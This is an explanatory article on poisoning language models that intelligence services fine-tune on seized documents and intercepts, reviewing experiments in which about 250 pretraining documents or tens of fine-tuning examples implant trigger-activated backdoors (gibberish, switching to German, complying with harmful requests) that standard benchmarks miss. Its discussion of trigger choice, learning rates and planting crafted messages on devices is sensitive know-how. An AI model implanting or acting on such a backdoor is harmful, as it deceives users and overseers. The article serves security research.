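# How few poisoned documents can implant behaviors in language models fine-tuned on captured material

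## Training language models on seized documents and intercepts

Data poisoning means placing crafted examples in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace its use against deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in a set of training images and so taught an image classifier to misread signs that carried one. Attacks followed on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and much machine translation, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. The usual worry is about public data, since developers train on text from the open web and on shared datasets that strangers can alter. Intelligence services have a harder problem, because they have good reasons to adapt language models to their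 large stores of text taken from an adversary, and the adversary wrote much of it.

Captured material is text that an intelligence service obtains from an adversary without consent, including seized papers, the contents of phones and laptops, and intercepted messages. The American military calls work on the physical material document and media exploitation, or DOMEX. The Department of Defense's *DoD Document and Media Exploitation (DOMEX)* (2011), a directive that was revised in 2020 and is still in force, defines this as processing, translating, analyzing and passing on paper documents and electronic media that the government physically holds and the public cannot see. Intercepts fall outside that definition because a service copies them in transit and never holds the device. Once transcribed, they are much the same as seized documents for training a language model, since both are foreign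 text, often informal, and written for somebody else.

### The size of a seizure

In May 2011 American forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and took his papers and computer files. The CIA (2017) released nearly 470,000 of those files, in addition to three smaller releases by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2017 release included bin Laden's personal journal and more than 18,000 document files, about 79,000 audio and image files, and more than 10,000 videos. Those categories total about 107,000 files. The release also included operating-system files, but the agency didn't say how many.

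The total number of files is a poor guide to how much al-Qaeda wrote, because documents made up about 4 percent of them. The CIA held back malware, blank and duplicate files, and copyrighted films such as *Antz* and *Cars*, among other items. The usable training text for a language model is mostly the 18,000 documents, plus any speech an intelligence service chooses to transcribe.

Later seizures have been far larger. In December 2023 the Israeli army said its troops had collected 65 million digital files and half a million physical documents in Gaza. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the collection began with the ground invasion of October 27, two months earlier. The file count is nearly 140 times that of the Abbottabad release, though the same caution about operating-system files and films presumably applies. According to JNS's *65 million files*, the material came from laptops,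 flash drives, notebooks, maps, ledgers and body cameras, and went to Amshat, the military intelligence unit that sorts it. Cronk (2016), in *OIR Official*, used different units, reporting that the coalition fighting the Islamic State around Manbij, in Syria, had recovered four terabytes, or about 10,000 items, where one item might be a whole laptop or a single notebook.

No staff of linguists can read seized documents and intercepts as fast as they arrive. *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (Valeros, Širokova et al., 2024) puts a human translator's output at about 2,000 words a day. Assuming, only to give a sense of scale, that the Abbottabad documents averaged 500 words each, one person would need 4,500 working days to translate them.

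Services value the material because its owners did not expect an outsider to read it. During the campaign against the Islamic State, 9News quoted Yacoub, an official at an American exploitation center, who called the data on seized devices "ground truth". She argued that people do not lie to their own phones, and said, "The adversaries don't lie to them either." Her center's technicians recovered 60 to 80 percent of the data even from damaged devices or after deletion, so a collection can include text its owner meant to discard. Her premise is sound when a phone's owner had no warning, but weaker when an adversary expects to lose devices and has time to prepare them.

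### Why services adapt models to captured material

General-purpose models already translate standard written languages well, but captured text is often in dialect, which people use when they text their friends. Most testing of Arabic models has used Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a benchmark of question answering in the major dialects, was meant to fill that gap. It reports that telling a model which dialect it is reading does not reliably improve its answers, and calls for training aimed at dialects directly. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tested 16 language models on 16 dialects, in both directions between Arabic and English, and still describes the task as challenging, with large regional differences even within a single country.

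Code words are harder to translate because no public text explains them. When an ordinary word has a private meaning, a general model will translate the ordinary meaning and produce a fluent but incorrect sentence. The information needed to correct the error is often elsewhere in the captured material. JNS reports that Israeli troops in Gaza found a map of tunnel shafts in one Hamas commander's home and the key to it in another operative's home, and that the map became useful only when analysts put the two together. Handwriting can introduce errors before translation begins, because software must first convert the page into characters, and it does better on clean print than on hurried script full of private abbreviations.

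Valeros and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to handle jargon when translating messages from NoName057(16), a Russian-speaking hacktivist group. They downloaded 5,455 messages from the group's public Telegram channel and asked a native Russian expert to translate the first 130 by hand. The training set had 100 examples, 75 of them translated messages and 25 of them vocabulary items that the expert had chosen from words the model got wrong. They used another 25 messages to check progress during training and kept the other 30 for testing. Seven Russian speakers then compared translations without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the fine-tuned model's version in 64 percent of 103 judgments.

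That trial was small and used a model that its maker has long since replaced. The messages were public, so they were not strictly captured material. Still, a hundred examples were enough to produce a difference that readers noticed, which shows how little data a service might use.

### Public programs

The National Media Exploitation Center was the American hub for this work for two decades. The government set it up in 2001 to coordinate several agencies' analysis of documents and media from Afghanistan and other war zones. The Department of Defense made it the central clearinghouse for documents and media that the department's forces collected. DC3, the department's cyber crime center, lists itself as a partner, along with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and two other agencies.

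According to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency has merged the center with its open-source intelligence center, which works on publicly available information, to form the National Digital Exploitation and Open Source Center. Scott Kirkpatrick, the agency's director for science and technology, said one reason for the merger was that the two organizations had not been making integrated investments in machine learning. He also said that the agency puts the AI it uses through a "quality assurance framework", which checks that a system is explainable and meets analysts' professional standards.

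In December 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced a contract with the Californian company LILT to bring its translation platform to hundreds of users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. LILT had customized the platform with specialized vocabularies for foreign technical documents. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use*, by early 2026 an Army institute had used it to translate the whole curriculum of an eleven-month staff course in a few weeks, work that used to take a year. LILT also lists support for "direct action missions" among the platform's uses.

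Intelligence agencies still use human translators. The FBI (2026) told Congress in March that the National Virtual Translation Center, which it manages for the intelligence agencies, handles more than 140 languages and dialects through a dispersed network of translators. Archived translations of this kind are a natural source of training examples for a translation model.

These American accounts describe tools and organizations, but none mentions training a model on captured material. The clearest public case is a model that Israeli military intelligence trained on intercepted Arabic conversations.

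### How a model learns from text

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together determine how probable the model makes each possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Pretraining is the long first stage that sets the weights. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this lowers a quantity called the loss:

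*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the passages, because the correct next token is already in the text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specialized dataset. One form of it, continued pretraining, uses the same procedure and formula as the original training and changes only the text. A service would feed in raw messages and documents, and the model would learn their spellings, names and phrasing. This suits a service that has a lot of captured material but few translations of it.

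Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs. Each pair has an input *x*, such as an intercepted message, and a training target *y*, which is the text the model should produce: a reference translation, a label, a summary. In the usual arrangement the loss covers only the target:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Supervised training pushes the model to produce the target when given a similar message, not to reproduce the message itself. Some teams also compute the loss on the input, which makes the supervised run partly continued pretraining.

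LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, can do either kind of fine-tuning with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For example, a single block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to this block the product of two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which has the same shape. Training then adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in the thin grids, about 0.4 percent as many as in the block. Using LoRA does not change whose text the model is trained on.

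A service can also combine these stages, using continued pretraining on a large set of raw intercepts and then supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand translated ones.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

A backdoor is an implanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Early attacks on language models used a meaningless string of letters as the trigger. Fendley and colleagues also describe subtler triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss a successful backdoor because the model performs about as well as an untampered one on inputs without the trigger.

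Suppose a service fine-tunes a translation model on 20,000 pairs, 50 of which an adversary crafted. The poison count is 50, and the poisoning rate, or the poison's share of the training data, is 0.25 percent. Adding 180,000 untampered pairs lowers the rate to 0.025 percent but leaves the count at 50. A 2025 experiment tested which of the two numbers determines whether an attack works, and found that 250 documents poisoned models of every size the researchers tried.

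Testers measure the attack success rate by giving the fine-tuned model new passages that contain the trigger. If the model shows the implanted behavior on 160 of 200 passages, the rate is 80 percent. Testers also need passages without the trigger to tell whether the trigger causes the behavior or the model shows it on every passage.

The poison count covers only examples that reach the training set. If an adversary leaves a thousand crafted documents in a building that nobody searches, the count is zero. In a small dataset, even a few poisoned examples make up a large share of the data. Valeros and colleagues trained on a hundred examples, so one poisoned example would have been 1 percent.

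In their review, Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, which alters only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. An adversary whose files a service has seized can only poison data, and will rarely know how the service trains its models. Fendley and colleagues point out that many published experiments assume the attacker does know the victim's training procedure.

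The other distinction is whether the attacker changes the training target. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some examples and changes their labels. In clean-label poisoning, every training target is correct for its input, as a human labeler would judge it. An attacker who tampers with a public dataset of labeled examples can change both the input and the label, while someone whose messages are intercepted writes only the input.

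### Who writes the training target

How much of a training example an adversary controls therefore depends on the route by which captured text enters the model.

| Route | What the model reads | Training target | Who wrote the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on raw captured text | The earlier part of a document | The next token of the same document | The adversary |
| Supervised fine-tuning on linguists' work | A captured passage | A translation, label or summary | The service's linguists or analysts |
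| Supervised fine-tuning on model-written labels | A captured passage | Another model's translation, label or summary | A machine |
| Back-translation, for a model that translates into English | A machine's foreign-language version of an English text | The original English text | Whoever wrote the English |
| Back-translation, for a model that translates into the adversary's language | A machine's English version of a captured text | The captured text | The adversary |

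Model-written labels are attractive because translators are scarce, which is also why captured material is hard to read. A service can have a strong general model translate 50,000 messages overnight, then train a smaller model on the results for use on its own closed network. It can do this without anyone looking at any of the message and translation pairs.

Back-translation creates extra training pairs for a translation model by machine-translating text in the target language (the one the model will write in) into the source language. The machine translation becomes the input, and the original text becomes the training target. To train a model that translates Arabic into English this way, a service needs English text, which an adversary will seldom have written. A service that wants a model to write convincing Arabic would start from Arabic text, and captured messages are an obvious source.

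Real datasets mix these routes. Some of the targets that Valeros and colleagues used were model translations that the Russian expert had corrected. These targets keep some of the model's wording, and any error the expert missed was used in training as the correct answer.

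## The 2025 experiment in which 250 documents poisoned models of every size

Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoning during pretraining described the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) set that share at 0.1 percent. The team trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. One attack made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its confidential instructions, a third was meant to switch off its safety training, and a fourth biased its opinions without any trigger. The team then put every model through post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. All the attacks except the one on safety training still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack was the strongest, and it survived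 post-training even when the team cut the poison to 0.001 percent of the data.

Poisoning 0.1 percent of a large model's training data takes a lot of text: a billion tokens if the model trains on a trillion. Zhang and colleagues considered this practical because earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, enough to poison up to 0.27 percent of one open training set. But their experiment could not show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned text or the amount. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 percent always meant 100 million tokens of poison, and lowering the share lowered the amount by the same factor.

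### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two quantities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that a 2022 study had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount.

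That gives eight combinations of model and dataset. The team tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, for a total of 24 set-ups. Because training runs on the same data differ slightly, they ran each set-up three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up tag), then random tokens. Because the attacker also wrote the text after the trigger, each document directly trained the model to predict gibberish there. An adversary has the same control over the training target in continued pretraining on raw captured text. In its account of the study, Anthropic explains that it chose gibberish because researchers can measure it on a model fresh from pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning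 for a particular task.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the loss from the previous section averaged over the *T* tokens of a text and then exponentiated:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had noticeably broken down at that level. The increase measures how random the output became, not how often the attack worked.

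The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it succeeded at every size and with every amount of clean text, and the rise in perplexity for the four standard models had passed 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each dataset gives the poisoning rate:

| Model | Tokens of training text | Share that came from 250 poisoned documents |
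|---|---|---|
| 600M, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600M, twice the usual text | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2B, half the usual text | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2B, twice the usual text | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The rate in the last row is about one forty-third of the rate in the first, and 250 documents were enough in both. Under the older assumption of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens to poison the 13B model, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

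The older and newer results roughly agree when both are counted in poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect when at least 0.001 percent of their dataset was poisoned, which was a million tokens, but not at 0.0001 percent, or 100,000 tokens. In the 2025 runs, 168,000 poisoned tokens failed and 420,000 worked. The two teams wrote different kinds of poisoned text and measured at different stages of training, so only the order of magnitude is comparable.

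Anthropic's charts show that with 500 poisoned documents, all four standard models began to produce gibberish about a quarter of the way through training, and their perplexity had risen by 355 to 460 by the end. With 250, the 2B model began shortly before the midpoint, the 7B and 13B models at 55 to 60 percent of the way through, and the 600M model at about 75 percent. The 600M model also had the smallest final rise in perplexity, about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

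Those starting points, converted from training time, lie between roughly 110 and 190 poisoned documents. The runs with 100 poisoned documents ended just short of that range, which would explain why they failed completely. The title has "near-constant" rather than "constant" because the smallest model needed somewhat more poison than the rest, even though it had the least clean text to dilute it.

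### Switching from English to German

A model might learn to produce gibberish more easily than it learns a change that leaves its output fluent, so Souly and colleagues also tried a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To save computing, they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-weight version from its halfway point, with poisoned documents mixed in. This is closer to continued pretraining on captured material than the runs from scratch are, since a service would also start from a model that somebody else had trained.

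Training programs process text in batches and adjust the weights once per batch. Each Pythia batch held 1,024 passages. The researchers varied the proportion of poisoned passages within a batch and how often a batch contained any poison. Across 300 batches, these choices gave overall poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, or about 300 to 15,000 poisoned passages.

They then compared the runs after each had processed the same number of poisoned passages. Runs with a low poisoning rate had by then processed far more clean text than runs with a high rate, but the attack success rates were similar.

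The attack needed more poisoned passages in total when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because a realistic attacker's documents would rarely be concentrated in the same batch. They would be more concentrated in a small captured dataset than on the open web, but perhaps not by enough to matter. If 250 of the 18,000 Abbottabad documents were poisoned, and each filled one passage, a batch of 1,024 would contain about 14 of them, or 1.4 percent.

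Clean text that the model had read before the poison arrived made no clear difference either. The team took saved copies from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and gave each one a series of batches made up entirely of poisoned passages. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, though the last had read four times as much clean text as the first. A formula that the researchers fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the size of the dataset:

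attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^*β*)

Here *β* is the amount of poison. If *β* counts fully poisoned batches, the reading that matches the experiment, the formula gives a success rate of 0.5 percent with no poison, 14 percent after one batch, 48 percent after two and 90 percent after four. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit such data about as well.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team trained for at least 1,700 more batches without poison, and the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent. How fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poison earlier, but they had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. In one case the rate fell faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 batches.

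Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German at phrases that only resembled the trigger, but training on a little clean text corrected this. Anyone testing the model would then have been less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. Standard tests would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight common benchmarks.

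### Why the count might stay the same

More clean text should dilute the poison. Citing earlier research on model size, Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset this dilution because they learn from fewer examples, but they did not test this explanation separately. In their main runs, model size and the amount of clean text grew together, so dilution offset by faster learning would look the same as no dilution.

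The runs with half and twice the usual text offer a partial check. Within a single model size, four times as much clean text hardly changed the number of poisoned documents at which gibberish began. Dilution therefore seems to have little effect over that range, leaving little for a larger model's faster learning to offset. The runs also allow a rough comparison across sizes, because the 2B model on half its usual text and the 600M model on twice its usual text trained on similar amounts, 20 and 24 billion tokens. In Anthropic's charts, the 2B model began producing gibberish after about 100 to 200 poisoned documents, and the 600M model after about 150 to 250. This difference is in the direction expected if larger models learn faster, but the ranges overlap and each rests on a few runs.

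Based on the density results, Souly and colleagues also suggested that a model may need a minimum number of weight adjustments that include some poison. If so, packing many poisoned passages into one batch wastes some of them. When an attacker's documents are spread thinly through a huge dataset, most will probably land in separate batches, so the number of poisoned adjustments nearly equals the number of documents. The team left this hypothesis for later work. In their experiments, four adjustments were enough when every passage in the batch was poisoned, which suggests that any minimum depends on how strong each adjustment is.

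Clean text may even help an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could fail to learn a backdoor when fine-tuned on a small poisoned set alone, yet learn it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones that had the same task and format. The clean examples apparently made it clear which input feature went with the unusual behavior. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't directly explain the pretraining result, but they are evidence against the assumption that clean data can only dilute the poison.

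In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived exactly how poisoning affects a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share *π* of one class, moves those points by a trigger of strength *α*, and flips their labels. If the neuron can use only features fixed before training, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to *π*^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt a feature to the data, as modern networks do, the required strength scales as *π*^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets matched the prediction.

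Seddik and Seddik offer this mechanism to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, but it is only a partial explanation. Between the standard 600M and 13B models, the poison's share of the data fell by a factor of about 22. Under their formula for adaptable features, the trigger would then need to be about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Either that trigger was already stronger than the 600M model required, or the single-neuron model leaves out something about language models.

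None of these explanations applies to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of pretraining text and measured how well the models then predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. Adding clean data should still help against this kind of sabotage.

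### How far the result reaches

Both behaviors in the pretraining experiments were simple. Anthropic notes that earlier research had found insecure code and ways around safety rules harder to implant than gibberish. The 250-document figure has not held for every later attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports no successes with 250 documents when the behavior was running a malicious command.

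The triggers were also unusually easy to learn. The made-up tag and the three Latin-sounding words almost never appear in ordinary text, so the training data contained no clean examples (untampered text showing the correct continuation after the same words) to compete with the poisoned ones. An adversary who wanted a translation model to mishandle a common word would face many clean examples. The gibberish and German experiments therefore tested conditions that favor the attacker, and 250 is not a safe estimate of how many documents an everyday trigger would require.

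Souly and colleagues built all the gibberish documents in the same way, so their results don't show whether the attack depends on the number of documents or the number of poisoned tokens. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one page into a training set could make the page longer. It is unknown whether one very long document would work as well as 250 short ones. If weight adjustments are what matter, the answer would depend on how the training program splits the document.

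The largest model had 13 billion weights. Up to that size, the researchers found no sign that larger models require more poisoned documents. They repeated the comparison in fine-tuning and got similar results. They made no firm prediction for larger models.

They also did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training. They tried a simplified version on Pythia, using 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This was a demanding test for the backdoor because the new examples directly opposed the implanted behavior. A defender who didn't know what that behavior was could not choose examples so well. Zhang and colleagues had found that the gibberish attack survived ordinary post-training but the attack on safety training did not. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that shifted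 a model's preference between two named entities. Instruction tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

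## How many poisoned examples fine-tuning took

A service that adapts a model to captured material will usually fine-tune a finished chat model on a few thousand examples. Souly and colleagues also compared the effects of the number and the proportion of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Tens of poisoned examples were enough to implant a behavior, compared with 250 documents in pretraining, and that number changed very little when the dataset grew a hundredfold.

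The fine-tuning runs used two models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, which a service could download and train on its own closed network. Customers could fine-tune the other model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, only by uploading their examples to its owner, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-Turbo and its fine-tuned versions, so outside researchers can no longer repeat those runs.

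### Making Llama comply with requests it would refuse

Chat models are safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor in the Llama experiments was meant to make the model comply with such requests when they ended with the trigger, the same three Latin-sounding words as in the Pythia runs. Without the trigger, the model was meant to refuse as usual.

Each poisoned example was a harmful question with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer. For each one, the team added an untampered example, a harmful question without the trigger followed by a refusal. The rest of the dataset was harmless questions and answers. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones therefore contained 50 refusals and 9,900 harmless exchanges.

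In this design the attacker writes both the question and the answer, so the counts below are a reasonable guide to continued pretraining on captured text but weak evidence about training on linguists' translations.

The team kept the test questions separate and removed training questions that resembled them, so a high score could not come from memorized answers. They also dropped any question that Llama did not already refuse. They trained for one pass over the examples, in batches of 32, and ran each setting five times, highlighting the median.

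GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged whether each answer complied or refused. An attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model complied with a harmful request that ended in the trigger. Clean accuracy was the share of requests without the trigger on which the fine-tuned model behaved normally. Near-trigger accuracy was the same share for requests that ended in a phrase similar to the trigger.

Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high. In one model that the team examined closely, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, the attack success rate was 96 percent, clean accuracy was 100 percent and near-trigger accuracy was 93 percent. This model gave harmful answers to about seven in a hundred requests containing lookalike phrases and to none of the ordinary requests.

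The team also gave the model 100 questions from each of three standard benchmarks. On the easiest, a set of school science questions, the original Llama answered 95 correctly, a version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples answered 50, and the poisoned version answered 75. The poisoned version also did better on the other two benchmarks, so anyone choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked it. Souly and colleagues think the poisoned version may have done better because its training data was more varied. They attribute part of the drop in both versions to format, because the benchmarks required the letter of an answer and the training data contained only free-form replies.

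When the team held the number of poisoned examples fixed and raised the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack success rate hardly changed. The poisoning rate over the whole dataset fell a hundredfold, but none of the harmless examples they added contained a harmful question. Among the harmful questions, which were the examples relevant to the behavior, exactly half had the trigger and a harmful answer at every dataset size.

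The refusals may even have helped the attack, as closely matched clean examples did in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. In one of their tests, the backdoor disappeared when they replaced all the matched examples with general instruction data. When they replaced half, its success rate fell from 34 percent to 28 or 10 percent, depending on where the replacement answers came from. The Llama experiments always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, so the results cannot separate their effects.

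### Switching languages in GPT-3.5-Turbo

The experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo included a better test of dilution, in which all the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. The team started from 125,000 English questions with English answers. To poison an example, they added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with a German translation written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A dataset of 100,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, still had 99,950 English questions with English answers.

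In fine-tuning datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate above 80 percent. That range is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

The range is wide partly because there were few runs. At the two smaller dataset sizes, the team ran most settings twice, with a third run around the threshold, where results varied most. At 100,000 examples, where each run cost more, they ran most settings once. As in pretraining, no clean example contained the trigger words.

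The team also tried the harmful-request backdoor on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama had. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the team could only list possible reasons, such as LoRA, a different learning rate or a different model size.

Tan, Huang and Li (*The 'Sure' Trap*, 2025) also found that the attack's success leveled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

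### What the fitted curves show

Souly and colleagues then looked for formulas that relate the attack success rate to the poison count *β* and the dataset size *n*. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds candidate formulas from a short list of operations and repeatedly varies the ones that fit best. For the harmful-request backdoor in Llama, it produced:

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

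For language switching in GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

In the Llama formula, the exponent of *n* is 0.86^*β*. With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 0.86/*n*, or practically zero. Each poisoned example makes the exponent 14 percent smaller. As the exponent approaches zero, *n* raised to that exponent approaches 1 for any dataset size, and the success rate levels off at 86 percent. The GPT-3.5-Turbo formula has the same structure, but its exponent shrinks by 10 percent per example and its success rate levels off at 100 percent.

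Setting the GPT-3.5-Turbo formula equal to 0.8 and solving for the poison count gives:

*β* = ln[ ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/0.8) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size *n* is inside two nested logarithms, so even a very large difference in *n* barely changes *β*. The Llama formula can be solved the same way.

| Training examples | Poisoned examples for 80% success, Llama curve | Poisoned examples for 80% success, GPT-3.5-Turbo curve | Measured range for GPT-3.5-Turbo (50 to 90) as a share of the data |
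|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 5–9% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 0.5–0.9% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 0.05–0.09% |

More clean data offers some protection when the number of poisoned examples is well below the threshold, but almost none once it reaches the threshold. On the Llama curve, the success rate with 10 poisoned examples is 19 percent in a dataset of 1,000 and 7 percent in a dataset of 100,000. With 30, the rates are 80 and 76 percent.

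The curves are much less reliable for locating the threshold. The GPT-3.5-Turbo curve passes 80 percent success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but in the experiments this took 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues report an average error of less than one percentage point for that curve, which is hard to reconcile with the gap unless most of the points they fitted were at counts where success was already close to zero or 100 percent. The Llama curve cannot rise above 86 percent, but the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96 percent.

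Souly and colleagues warn that a small change in the data, or in the operations the program may use, can produce a different formula. The formulas also give absurd results far outside the tested range. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo curve, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doubles from its value for the smallest dataset only at about 10^75 training examples. The weak dependence on dataset size is well supported between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, because the measurements show it without any formula. The table does not give a number of poisoned examples below which a service would be safe.

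### Learning rate

The learning rate, which sets how far training shifts the weights after each batch, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than dataset size did. OpenAI let customers adjust it with a multiplier. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the team needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80 percent success with a multiplier of 16, and 90 with a multiplier of 1. Their main runs used a multiplier of 2. Lower learning rates also required more poisoned examples for Llama, in datasets of 10,000.

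A service chooses its own learning rate, and an attacker will seldom know it. A low rate makes an attack harder, but the model also learns less from each correct translation or label. The service could compensate by training on the dataset several times, as teams often do with small datasets, but the model would then see each poisoned example several times too. That would probably reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues used every example only once, so their experiments did not test this.

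The Llama runs don't support a suggestion from the pretraining experiments that a model needs a minimum number of weight updates that include some poison. With 1,000 examples in batches of 32, a run has only about 31 updates, and 30 poisoned examples placed at random would fall into about 19 of them. With 100,000 examples, there are more than 3,000 updates, and nearly every poisoned example would fall into a different one. If the number of poisoned updates decided the outcome, the smaller dataset should need more poison, but on the fitted curve it needs slightly less, 30 examples against 34. Dilution in the larger dataset may have hidden the effect.

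### Poison that arrives in one batch

All the counts so far come from runs where the team shuffled the poison through the training data. But captured material may arrive as several thousand documents from one raid, followed by months of few intercepts. If an adversary planted the poison on one set of devices, it could all arrive in one delivery.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the poison's position in training mattered, using datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They placed all the poisoned examples, with their matching refusals, at either the beginning or the end of Llama's training. The attack worked best when they instead shuffled the poison evenly through the data, as training programs normally do. Poison at the end worked about as well with at least 100 examples, but failed with fewer. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective by the time training finished.

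Souly and colleagues were surprised that 20 poisoned examples had an effect at the beginning of training but not at the end. They concluded that fine-tuning on harmless examples had made the model harder to poison, without fully erasing what it had already learned. Consistent with this, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 harmless ones than after about 10,000. The amount of clean data mattered here, unlike in the shuffled runs or the Pythia result, where models trained on very different amounts of clean text were about equally easy to poison. The team has no good explanation for this.

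Many training runs gradually reduce the learning rate. With this schedule, poisoned examples shuffled through the data worked as before, but those placed at the end failed because the weights were barely changing by then.

If a service pools everything it has collected and retrains from the original model each time, it recreates the conditions of the shuffled experiment, and poisoned examples from separate seizures add up. Twenty crafted messages on each of three phones would make 60, which is within the range that worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

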